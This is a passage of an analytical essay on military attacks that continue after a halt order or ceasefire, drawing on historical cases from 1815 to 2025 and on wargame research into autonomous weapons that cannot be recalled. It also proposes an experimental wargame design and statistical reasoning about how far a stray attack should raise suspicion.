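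An officer might fire even after receiving the order. According to Roosevelt, Captain Bartholomew of the British warship Erebus learned of the peace officially on 25 February. About three weeks later, off the coast of Georgia, he fired on an American gunboat carrying dispatches to Bartholomew's own admiral. Nobody was hurt, and Bartholomew apologized and let the gunboat go.

### Manila

By 1898 governments could telegraph most of their commanders, and the agreement that suspended the Spanish-American War had no staggered deadlines. Hostilities were to stop on signature, and each government was to notify its commanders as soon as possible, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Protocol for the End of Hostilities with Spain*. But Manila, the capital of the Spanish Philippines, no longer had a telegraph link. George Dewey, the American squadron commander there, had cut the cable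 on 2 May after the Spanish governor refused to let him use it, according to the Command's *Introductory Essay* on the campaign.

The protocol was signed in Washington at 4:23 p.m. on 12 August, according to a contemporary report in Georgia Historic Newspapers. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that the Navy Department telegraphed its commanders at once, but a message for Dewey had to go the last leg by ship from Hong Kong. American forces attacked and took Manila on 13 August. The news probably arrived on 16 August, though the only source for that date here is a blog post, PinoyBuilt's *The Cable Was Cut* (2026).

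When the war was suspended, it was already about half past five in the morning of 13 August in Manila, where clocks were about 13 hours ahead of Washington's. The Spectator reported a week later that the fleet took up its positions at about a quarter to nine, little more than three hours after the suspension. Histories usually say that the attack came a day after the protocol, which is correct by local dates but overstates the gap. Even with a working cable, Washington would have had to act fast to stop the attack.

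The Americans had also turned down a pause that might have prevented the battle. *Rear Admiral George Dewey, Commander, Asiatic Squadron, to Secretary of the Navy* reports that the Spanish governor asked for time to consult Madrid through Hong Kong, which would have taken several days. Dewey and the American army commander refused on 10 August. The two sides then secretly arranged a mock battle so that the Spanish could say they had defended the city and the Americans could keep Filipino revolutionaries out of it.

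The late attack caused a legal quarrel but did not restart the war. Thiébaut, the French diplomat who spoke for Spain in Washington, argued in *Mr. Thiébaut to Mr. Hay* on 4 October that Manila's surrender was void because the protocol had already suspended hostilities. He blamed the Americans for cutting the cable. The protocol allowed the United States to occupy Manila until a peace treaty, but Spain held that this gave the Americans only the authority they needed to keep public order. The surrender terms would have given them wider rights. Spain also wanted to use its surrendered troops against the Filipino revolutionaries. The American government replied that it made no difference whether the occupation rested on the protocol or the surrender terms.

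Spain had lost its main squadrons at Manila Bay and Santiago de Cuba and was in no position to resume the war over this. It gave up the Philippines in the peace treaty of December 1898. A stronger country with the same complaint might have gone further than written protests.

### German submarines in May 1945

On 4 May 1945 Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler as Germany's head of state, ordered all German submarines to stop attacking and return to base. The next afternoon U-853 sank the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. On 7 May U-1023 sank a Norwegian minesweeper in the English Channel, and late that evening U-2336 sank two merchant ships near the Firth of Forth in Scotland.

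We can't say for certain why the crews of U-853 and U-2336 attacked. American warships sank U-853 on 6 May, killing everyone aboard. Emil Klusmeier, who commanded U-2336, survived and said he had not received the halt order, but not everyone believed him. His account is possible because a submerged submarine can receive only very low radio frequencies, and only near the surface. A crew hiding from destroyers could therefore miss a message even if headquarters repeated it.

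All four sinkings also came before Germany's general surrender took effect at 11:01 p.m. on 8 May, so although the crews had missed or disobeyed Dönitz's order, they had not violated the surrender.

The submarine attacks did not delay the peace. The Allies had demanded unconditional surrender and were getting it, so they had no concessions to withdraw and little reason to prolong a war they had won. The case is therefore very weak evidence of how two undefeated enemies would respond to a submarine attack during a truce.

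### Luxembourg in 1914

Late halt orders might be more dangerous before a war than after one, because neither side has yet agreed to stop. The best-known attempt to halt an army before a war took place on 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered the German army to mobilize, and its plan required troops to enter Luxembourg that evening to secure the railways. Then his ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France.

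The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east against Russia instead. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise a new deployment for so many men. The Kaiser then bypassed Moltke and had an aide order the division at Trier not to cross into Luxembourg. By then, at about seven o'clock, a small party had occupied the railway station at the village of Troisvierges. A second party arrived by car about half an hour later and told the first that there had been a mistake.

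The Kaiser's halt order was late, but it reached the soldiers. It failed to keep the peace because it relied on a British offer that had never been made. King George V cleared up the misunderstanding that night, the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day. Moltke had objected to redirecting the whole army, which is far harder than holding one division at a border, so the episode does not prove that armies could not stop once mobilization began, as people sometimes claim.

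If the first party had been a swarm of drones programmed to destroy the station, the men in the car would have arrived too late to save it. That would have mattered if the British offer had been real. As it was, four hours later it would probably have made no difference to the war.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead and had been out of contact with Moscow for some time. The United States had sent the Soviet government a description of these surfacing signals days earlier, but Soviet submarine officers later said they never received it.

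Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling on board, helped to calm him. Other accounts put the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired. In these accounts, Savitsky thought he was under attack and prepared to dive and use the torpedo, until Arkhipov noticed that the Americans were only signalling. The witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing, but several agree that he considered it.

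B-59's officers did not know that the explosions were signals and that no war had begun. They had not missed a halt order, since Moscow had not ordered them to attack anything. If Savitsky had fired, the escalation would have been accidental, because Khrushchev was already looking for a way out of the crisis. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles the next day.

The United States also had forces it could not reach. In October the CIA had sent sabotage teams to Cuba as part of a campaign against Fidel Castro's government. Some of the teams were already on the island when the Kennedy administration suspended sabotage at the end of the month to protect the talks on removing the missiles. Cuban forces captured one team leader on 2 November. Some histories say another team blew up a factory on 8 November, but the evidence is disputed. The Soviet Union continued withdrawing its missiles regardless.

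Castro might have seen a bombed factory as proof that Kennedy's promise not to invade was worthless. But Khrushchev, not Castro, decided what happened to the missiles. The danger of a stray attack therefore depends partly on who suffers it and whether that party can end the settlement.

### The Mayaguez

The most controversial US attacks in the Mayaguez incident of 1975 continued because leaders wanted them to, although the incident resembles cases in which a halt came too late. On 12 May Cambodian forces seized the American container ship Mayaguez. Early on 15 May, Cambodian time, Phnom Penh radio announced that Cambodia would release the ship. At about the same time, US Marines were landing on the island of Koh Tang, where they wrongly expected to find the crew.

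The broadcast took more than an hour to reach President Gerald Ford. It did not mention the crew, and he had no direct channel to the Cambodian government, so the White House replied with a press statement offering to stop military operations once the crew was free. The Cambodians had by then put the men on a fishing boat, and an American destroyer picked them up at about 10 a.m. Carrier aircraft then bombed targets on the mainland. Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, knew the crew was safe and let the strikes continue. The administration defended the strikes as protection for the Marines still on Koh Tang.

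The Marines on Koh Tang could not immediately obey the order to stop because Cambodian fire had trapped them, and their commanders had to land reinforcements before they could get anyone off. Forty-one Americans died in the rescue operation, including 23 in a helicopter crash in Thailand before the landings began. Soldiers in close combat can't always stop when their government tells them to, even with every radio working, because withdrawing may be more dangerous than holding on.

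The crisis ended that day. Cambodia's new government had been in power for less than a month and had no means of retaliating against the United States.

### Did late attacks do less harm after a peace?

| Case | What happened | Why no halt came in time | Effect on the peace or crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock, 1815 | Seven British sailors died, six weeks after the deadline | News had not reached the ship, and the captain distrusted the enemy's word | None; he returned the captured ship |
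| Manila, 1898 | The city fell within about 12 hours of the signing | The cable was cut | A legal quarrel but no new fighting |
| German submarines, 1945 | Four ships sunk in three days | Crews missed the order or ignored it | None |
| Luxembourg, 1914 | Troops briefly occupied a railway station | They crossed before the order reached them | None; the war came for other reasons |
| Cuba, 1962 | A submarine crew considered firing a nuclear torpedo | The crew did not know what the signals meant | None, because nobody fired |
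| Mayaguez, 1975 | Bombing continued after the crew was free | Leaders chose to continue | The crisis ended the same day |

None of these late attacks restarted a war or wrecked a settlement. This favours the view that the problem is old and manageable, but six cases are too few to show that the risk is small. Only three of them followed a peace or an order to end a war. If each late attack had a 30% chance of reviving the war, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of the three did so (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

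The sample may also be biased toward harmless cases. When a late attack restarts a war, the injured side is likely to call it treachery, and historians may record a broken truce instead of a halt order that never arrived.

The quiet outcomes are usually attributed to one side's defeat or to a treaty that allowed for delay. Defeat fits 1898 and 1945 well. The treaty allowance fits the captures of February and March 1815, but not the attack on the Nautilus, which came after the allowance had run out. In that case, it probably mattered more that both countries had settled their terms, that the fight was small and far away, and that Warrington gave the ship back. The treaty was still useful because it specified what both governments should do about a late capture.

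There is less evidence that late attacks are more dangerous at the start of a crisis. None of the three crises grew worse because of a halt that came too late, and the claim rests mostly on B-59, which differed from the Peacock in its weapon as well as its timing. A nuclear torpedo fired six weeks after a peace would also have been extremely dangerous, and a few cannon shots in the Caribbean in October 1962 might have been contained. The day B-59 surfaced, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate.

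There is still good reason to expect a stray attack to be more dangerous in a crisis than after a treaty. After a treaty, both governments have agreed terms to return to, so they can treat the attack as an exception. In a crisis, each government is still guessing what the other will do, and an attack may convince it that the other has chosen war. The cases illustrate this argument but do little to prove it.

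None of these cases has the most worrying combination, in which two undefeated enemies stop fighting without settling their dispute and their agreement has no provision for late attacks. Several ceasefires of 2025 and 2026 come closer to this than Ghent or Manila did.

### Crews and machines

The comparison with crews also has limits, because people who are out of contact can still learn that a war is over. Boyce could send a boat with the news, and Warrington could have believed it. A crew might also hear it from a fisherman or a neutral ship, or read it in a newspaper, but a drone that has lost its link has no way to find out.

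People can also refuse to act. If the accounts of B-59 are right, Arkhipov talked another officer out of a decision that might have started a nuclear war. This is reassuring about human judgment but not about the system, because he could as easily have been on one of the other submarines sent to Cuba. A weapon programmed to attack when it detects a nearby explosion would have had no officer aboard to object.

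People can help repair the damage after a mistake. Warrington returned the Nautilus and then faced an inquiry, and Bartholomew apologized immediately. A drone can't return what it has captured or explain its actions, although a government can apologize for it.

On the other hand, the people involved caused much of the danger in these cases. Warrington hoped for valuable prizes, and Bartholomew fired on a boat he had no reason to fear. Savitsky had spent days in a submarine so hot that men fainted. A weapon with an expiring authorization would not have fired in the Sunda Strait, because the Peacock had been at sea for 158 days with no new orders.

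Crews were often out of contact for far longer than today's drones can fly, so a drone, which lacks judgment, has less time to attack after the fighting should have stopped. A weapon that waits on the seabed for three months is deployed for a long time, as the Peacock was, and like the drone it cannot receive word that the war is over.

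## What wargames have found about autonomous systems and de-escalation

Governments have little experience of crises in which both sides use autonomous weapons, so researchers have used wargames to see how people might handle one. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview there that wargames have human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Players usually take the roles of officials or commanders, read a briefing and decide what to do. The organisers then tell them what happens.

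### Speed and signals

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) draws on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve.

RAND's summary lists these events separately from the researchers' inferences about deterrence. One inference is that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalatory ones. That may well be right, but the summary doesn't describe a machine misreading a player's attempt to signal restraint. Burgess Laird, who argues elsewhere that autonomous weapons might exploit a lull, was one of the nine researchers, so the report does not independently support his argument.

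The summary also doesn't identify the event that escalated the crisis. "Inadvertent" is the right word if players put their systems on an automatic setting and misjudged how the other side would see this. If the systems fired before any player had decided to attack, the escalation was accidental by the definitions in *Dangerous Thresholds*.

A state could show restraint by switching a weapon back to a less autonomous setting, but only if the weapon can still receive the order and the opponent notices the change. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), states cannot readily verify whether a drone is under remote control or operating autonomously.

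RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Aquatic Tiger, the Atlantic Council's 2025 game about a conflict over Taiwan, offers similar evidence. Garlauskas reports that the American team's underwater drones added little to its signaling before the fighting because they operated largely out of sight. They were better suited to moving quietly into position. Their concealment is also a drawback for de-escalation, since a government can't show restraint by withdrawing a drone that the enemy never knew was there.

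### Losing a drone and being hit by one

Wargames run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, suggest that countries escalate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. CNAS similarly describes uncrewed systems as a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a smaller step than using a crewed ship or aircraft. A country that shoots down another's drone, for instance, shows that it is serious without killing anyone.

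But in a stray attack during a ceasefire, the drone is the attacker rather than the target, and the truck it hits may have people inside. The restraint suggested by Lin-Greenberg's games seems to depend on the absence of casualties, so the games are weak evidence of how a government would respond if its soldiers were killed.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which an autonomous weapon kills people by mistake. The sample grew from 107 players to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. A new AI system linked the defences of all the fleet's ships and could either fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person.

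In the first move, each team recommended rules for using the system. The organisers told some teams that tests had found it 70–85% accurate at assessing threats, and others that it was 95–99% accurate. They also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on what the human teams chose. This is surprising, but there were only about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

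In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system fired on the militia boats and caused heavy casualties. Some teams then learned that China had condemned the attack but called for calm and withdrawn its boats from around the American ships. Others learned that China was claiming control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. China's reaction significantly affected what the teams chose to do.

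The study also measured whether teams behaved consistently. The probability of an aggressive response in the second move was 94% after aggressive choices in the first and 65% after de-escalatory ones. The scoring makes it hard to judge whether even cautious officials usually turn aggressive after an accident, because only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory in the second move. Defending oneself, preserving the status quo and gathering foreign intelligence all counted as aggressive. A team that sent diplomats to apologize and asked its intelligence agencies what China might do next would have chosen one action of each kind. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

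A bigger limitation for understanding ceasefires is that the experts played the country whose weapon had killed people. Whether a truce survives a stray attack depends largely on how the attacked country reacts, and in this game the organisers had decided China's reaction beforehand. The list of responses also didn't include switching the system off, although a team could have added this in its written plan.

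### Not knowing what the other side's machines will do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023 to test how knowledge of a rival's AI affects a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power defending its ally Orange against Purple, another nuclear power. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one was told how capable Purple's AI was.

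The game had three rounds. In the first, Purple and Orange were in a standoff over a maritime dispute. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, airfields and ports with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

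Knowing about Purple's AI did not significantly change the overall strength of Green's first response, which parts of Purple's military network the players wanted to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But players who knew Purple's capabilities chose the mildest first responses ten times, compared with four times among players who didn't know them. The players who didn't know preferred responses of medium strength, partly to find out what Purple could do.

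The one significant difference came in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who didn't know chose a harder conventional response, and some argued for "escalating to de-escalate". If this result is right, a government that doesn't know whether an enemy can recall its own drones might respond more harshly to a stray attack. But that is an extrapolation, because the game dealt with AI throughout a country's military and government rather than individual weapons.

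Some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications network would leave its algorithms with old information and make their advice worse. Green's attack could also cut Purple's leaders off from their weapons, destroying the link they would need to obey a ceasefire.

CSIS treats the lack of differences elsewhere as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design provides little evidence either way, because both groups faced an opponent that used AI and differed only in what they knew about its AI. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include an opponent with no AI.

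With 29 players, the game could also detect only very large effects. If 30% of one group chose a forceful response, about 80% of the other group would have to do so for a standard test to detect the difference four times out of five. Even this is optimistic, because players discussed their options with others in their group and so didn't decide independently. The significant result could also be a false positive, since CSIS reports about six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one.

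CNAS and the Hoover Institution have examined whether rules could reduce this uncertainty. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, their exercise was set in the South China Sea six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and the United States and China both deployed large numbers of air, surface and underwater drones. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, had drafted several sets of safety rules, and the experts considered how those rules might work in the crisis.

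They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused, because at least one side's drones would then behave predictably. Shugart added that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway.

CNAS also recommends ways for uncrewed systems to indicate that their operators have lost control of them, which is the closest these games come to the problem of recall. A drone that broadcast a distress signal after losing its link wouldn't stop attacking, but it would warn people nearby and support its government's claim that it could not stop the drone. The signal would also reveal the drone's position, giving a commander a reason to disable the signal in wartime. CNAS warns that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis.

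### A frigate sinks and nobody claims it

The Aquatic Tiger wargame included underwater drones, which are probably among the hardest weapons to recall. An American team and a Chinese team played three turns over two days, and a control team decided the results.

The game began with a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, which required ships and aircraft to go to mainland ports for inspection. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Soon afterwards the frigate exploded and sank, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed the United States was involved. It declared a full blockade of Taiwan and then carried out limited strikes on Taiwanese bases.

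The American team had valued underwater drones partly because an opponent would find it hard to prove who owned them. Once China assumed they were American, this advantage shrank, and any attack by a drone risked further escalation. A government whose drones are hard to trace may therefore be blamed for attacks it didn't order. It would also struggle to prove its innocence if it couldn't say where its drones were.

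The sinking does not show that a stray weapon would cause the same reaction during a ceasefire. China had already started a quarantine and sunk a Taiwanese ship, and its team was looking for a way to force Taiwan to negotiate. The leader of the Chinese team also thought China would react differently to Taiwanese drones than to American ones, because it would see Taiwan's use of them as part of a domestic conflict.

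By the third turn of the game, Chinese forces were destroying American drones in the Taiwan Strait faster than new ones could arrive. They showed little concern about escalation, which fits the idea that people see drones as lower-stakes targets. Garlauskas writes that the game ended "with the conflict escalating and no end in sight". The game did not cover how individual autonomous attacks would be authorized, so it provides no evidence about withdrawing that authorization.

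### What the games left out

The reports on these games don't describe any test of whether players could stop weapons already on their way, or of whether a ceasefire would hold if they couldn't.

| Game | Reported scale | Control over weapons in use | Ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | One game | Players could change autonomy settings; no recall result reported | None reported |
| CSIS, 2023 | Two exercises, 29 players | No test of recall | None |
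| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | 48 teams, 214 players | Switching the system off was not a listed response | None |
| CNAS and Hoover, 2024 | One exercise | Players considered safety rules; no recall result reported | None reported |
| Garlauskas, played in 2025 | One game, three turns | Drones followed programmed instructions; no test of recall | None; the fighting was still escalating |

Some of these omissions are reasonable because the organisers were interested in other questions. But several features of the games made de-escalation unlikely or hard to see.

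One limitation of these wargames is a bias towards action. In the first CSIS round, each player had to choose three measures from a list of 24, so nobody could choose to do nothing. In the second, the players had to recommend a military response. People who give up a day for a crisis game probably expect to act anyway, and a list of measures encourages them. In a real ceasefire, the most important decision after a stray attack may be to wait a few hours before responding.

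Another problem is that the games followed scripts, so they can show whether players try to de-escalate but not whether de-escalation works. In the CSIS game, Purple escalated in every round, whatever the players did. This let the organisers compare the groups under identical conditions, but it meant that restraint could not succeed. Lamparth and colleagues also used a fixed second move, in which the weapon fired even if the team had advised against using it.

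Timothy Heath, a defence researcher, warns against using operational games, which follow military forces through a campaign, to study how wars end. The players in Aquatic Tiger, for example, worried about straits, minefields and supply routes. The American team represented the military rather than the president, and such a team can hold fire but can't offer political terms. A game that stops after three turns also rarely lasts long enough for both sides to decide that the war is doing them too much harm and look for a way to end it.

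Most of the games were also too small to show how often something would happen. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that organisers repeat many times to draw inferences. An exploratory game can reveal a possibility nobody had considered. RAND's game is useful in this way because it shows that escalation at machine speed can happen in at least one plausible sequence of decisions. It can't show whether this would happen in one crisis out of five or one out of a thousand.

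Adding more players does not by itself make a wargame's results replicable. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes exercises on nuclear crises and new technologies that ran eight times in a year with nearly 150 people. The organisers designed them to inform discussion and teach participants, not to produce replicable, quantifiable results.

The choice of players also matters. Lamparth and colleagues say their sample was biased towards the American perspective, and CSIS recommends including more people from other countries. It would make sense for research on ceasefires to recruit officers and diplomats who have had to maintain one.

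### A game that would test recall

Leys proposed comparing crises with and without autonomous weapons. That would measure the effect of autonomy as a whole, including its speed and the fact that no pilot is at risk. Isolating the effect of recall would require using the same autonomous weapons in every version of the game and changing only whether their owner can stop them.

Another article in War on the Rocks describes analytic wargames as experiments in which organisers control the variables, run enough games for statistical tests and examine specific hypotheses. A recall game could follow this model. Suppose North and South have fought for three weeks and agree to a ceasefire at noon. South has forty loitering munitions in the air, and each will expire by six o'clock. Five players form North's government, while the organisers play South from a script. South keeps the ceasefire as long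 as North does, so North's restraint can succeed.

The organisers would randomly assign each team to one of four versions.

| | No late strike | One late strike kills twelve soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| South can recall its weapons | A | B |
| South cannot recall its weapons | C | D |

The game would then run as follows:

1. Before noon, North's players read the terms and an intelligence report that states whether South can recall its munitions. They decide whether to accept the ceasefire and how far to stand their own forces down.
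2. At 12:40 in versions B and D, they learn that a drone has killed twelve soldiers. They don't yet know why.
3. They choose a response. They can wait, ask South for an explanation, put their air defences on alert, strike back once or resume the war.
4. South replies. In version B it says that it recalled its munitions and one didn't respond. In version D it says that it cannot reach any of them and that the last will expire at six.
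5. North chooses again, and the game continues until six o'clock or until the ceasefire collapses.

In versions A and C, the organisers would pause at the same times and offer the same choices, but with no attack to report.

A wargame about a ceasefire should give players a short list of choices. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) reduces a war to a few key decisions about the use of force, such as whether to intensify it. A ceasefire game could do the same and list waiting first, so that players don't see it as a failure to take part.

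Comparing A with C would show whether the mere presence of weapons that cannot be recalled makes North less willing to accept a ceasefire or stand down. Comparing B with D would show how North's reaction to identical attacks depends on whether South could have recalled its weapons. North may more easily forgive an attack that nobody could have prevented than one South claims was a malfunction, in which case a single stray attack would be less dangerous when recall was impossible.

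Recall could still protect the ceasefire by making stray attacks less common. Let s be the probability of a late attack, c₀ the probability that the ceasefire collapses without one, and c₁ the probability that it collapses after one. The overall risk of collapse is:

(1 − s)c₀ + s·c₁

Suppose recall reduces s from 60% to 10%, and c₀ is 10% either way. If c₁ is 40% with recall and 25% without it, the overall risk is 13% with recall and 19% without. Recall lowers the overall risk even though North reacts more harshly to each attack. If c₁ without recall were only 15%, the two risks would be equal. These numbers are invented. The game could estimate c₀ and c₁, but s would have to come from tests of the weapons and their communications.

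The main difficulty would be finding enough players. The table shows how many games a standard test would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions at the 5% significance level.

| Ceasefires that collapse in each version | Games per version | Players for both versions, five per game |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 23 | 230 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 | 820 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 | 2,940 |

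*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame about cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players. In teams of five, that many people could play 116 games, or 29 of each of four versions. This would be enough to detect a rise in the collapse rate from 20% to about 55%, but would often miss a rise to 40%. The organisers could learn more from each game by also recording how severely North responded and how long it waited.

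A later experiment could vary how long the weapons last. If teams tolerated munitions that expired by six o'clock but rejected a ceasefire with seabed weapons that lasted for 90 days, that would suggest that duration matters more than the lack of a link. Another version could give the weapons a timer and let South prove that the timer worked. Each addition would require dozens more games, so it would be better to begin with the four versions above.

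Organisers might want AI systems to play instead of people, because they could then run thousands of games at little cost. Some have already tried AI in other roles, as two National Security Institute papers show. *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a Taiwan crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which an off-the-shelf AI system played the adversary against NATO defence attachés in the Arctic. Neither tested autonomous weapons.

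Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI language models simulate whole teams in their wargame. The models agreed with the human experts on many choices but differed on others, and their simulated players seldom disagreed with each other. Describing every player as a pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the teams did. Newer models have replaced all three and might do better. But a recall game tests whether frightened or angry people will trust an enemy's explanation, so organisers would need evidence that a model reproduces those reactions before using it in place of human players. Until then, AI players would be more useful for finding confusing instructions and loopholes before the human players arrive.

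## How an attack after a ceasefire is read by the other side

When a drone kills soldiers an hour after a ceasefire begins, their government has to decide whether the other side lost control of a weapon (an involuntary defection) or deliberately broke its word. The two look the same to the people under attack, at least until somebody examines the wreckage. Wargames have not tested how governments make this judgment, but research on past ceasefires and several truces from 2025 and 2026 give some guidance.

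### Why some ceasefires last

In *Peace Time*, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna asks whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long it lasts. For 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945, she recorded what each agreement provided for and how long the two sides then stayed at peace.

Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a war will resume at a given moment if it hasn't already, and how much each feature of the agreement changes that risk. Modest differences in risk add up over time. If the risk were 10% a year, a ceasefire would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, compared with about 60% if the risk were 5%.

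Fortna's article *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) reports that stronger agreements made peace last longer. Demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from third parties, peacekeeping and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted. Fortna argues that such measures work by changing incentives, reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions and managing accidents. For example, a buffer zone keeps nervous patrols apart, and a joint commission lets officers discuss a shooting before their governments react.

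Fortna controls for other influences, including how decisive the victory was, how costly the war was and how strong each side was. She also finds that states usually invest more in keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep, which weakens the objection that strong agreements do little because states sign them when they already want peace. If she is right, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of strong agreements. Her conclusion is fairly convincing, although having only 48 cases makes it hard to separate the effects of measures that often appear together.

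Long-range drones weaken one of these measures, the buffer zone, because it works through distance. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a RAND report by Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), says that a buffer zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than past ones. A zone wide enough to stop a Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km, would include whole cities. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* predicts that violations there would involve mass drone salvos more than tanks crossing a demilitarized zone. Monitoring and joint commissions would therefore matter more.

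### How far one attack should raise suspicion

Suppose North and South have just agreed to a ceasefire, and North thinks there is a 10% chance that South means to cheat. If South does mean to cheat, there is an 80% chance that it will attack on the first day. South attacks once that day. How suspicious North should become depends on how likely an honest South would be to attack by accident.

Out of 1,000 hypothetical ceasefires of this kind, South means to cheat in 100 and attacks in 80 of those. In the other 900 it is honest and attacks only by accident. If the chance of an accident is 2%, there are 18 accidental attacks, so 80 of the 98 attacks are deliberate, or about 82%. If the chance is 50%, there are 450 accidental attacks, so only 80 of the 530 attacks are deliberate, or about 15%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

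| Chance of an accidental attack by an honest South | Suspicion after an attack | Suspicion after a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 2% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 15% | 4% |

If North knows that South has weapons in the air that it can't recall, it has good reason to forgive an attack. But South can exploit this. Suppose North resumes the war only when it thinks cheating is more likely than not. One attack is enough if the chance of an accidental attack is 2%, but if the chance is 50%, and the odds are the same every day, North would need to suffer attacks on five days in a row. If South knows this, it may find cheating more attractive, so North's initial 10% estimate of the chance of cheating may be too low.

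If the weapons expire, a side can pass off a deliberate attack as an accident only until they do. Once South's last drone has run out of power, the chance of an accident might fall from 50% to 2%. An attack at three in the afternoon, before the drones ran out, would then raise suspicion that it was deliberate to 15%, while the same attack at eight in the evening, after they had, would raise it to 82%. With seabed weapons that last for 90 days, a side could use the accident excuse for three months.

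The number of attacks also helps North judge whether South ordered any of them. In the earlier example, sixty loitering munitions made about 15 attacks after the halt. If each has a 25% chance of attacking, chance alone would produce 22 or more attacks only about 3% of the time. South could hide a handful of deliberate strikes among them, but could hardly hide a major offensive. This assumes that North knows how many drones were in the air and how good they are at finding targets, which it would have to estimate from experience during the war.

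### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes, Pakistan's head of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. A few hours later, residents of Srinagar, in Indian-administered Kashmir, heard explosions, and Indian officials reported drones. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, accused Pakistan of repeated violations. Pakistan's foreign ministry also accused India, but said it remained committed to the truce and that commanders should resolve any problems by talking to each other.

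The Indian general sent a warning over the two armies' hotline the next day, he and his counterpart spoke on 12 May, and the truce held. India had publicly treated the drones as violations but did not use them as a reason to resume its strikes.

There is no public proof that autonomy played any part. Neither government blamed a weapon that had lost contact. The timing also rules out a stray with the V2U's one-hour endurance, because any such drone still flying at eight o'clock must have taken off after the truce began. A larger drone could have been flying since the afternoon, but a unit that missed the ceasefire order, or a deliberate last shot, would explain the reports equally well.

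### Israel and Iran, June 2025

The ceasefire between Israel and Iran on 24 June 2025 nearly failed within hours. The Israeli prime minister's office said that the ceasefire was due to start at 7 a.m. and that Iran launched one missile at 7:06 and two more at 10:25, hurting no one. Iran denied firing after the deadline. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered heavy strikes on Tehran, and Israeli aircraft took off.

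President Trump told reporters that Israel was reacting to a rocket fired perhaps by mistake. He publicly demanded that Israel bring its pilots home and spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Israeli aircraft destroyed a radar near Tehran, and Israel called off the rest of the attack.

A launch crew might easily miss a deadline by six minutes, but the later missiles are harder to excuse. A ballistic missile flies for half an hour at most, so no missile launched before seven could still have been in the air at 10:25. If Israel's account is right, somebody in Iran fired them more than three hours into the truce, either against orders or without having received any.

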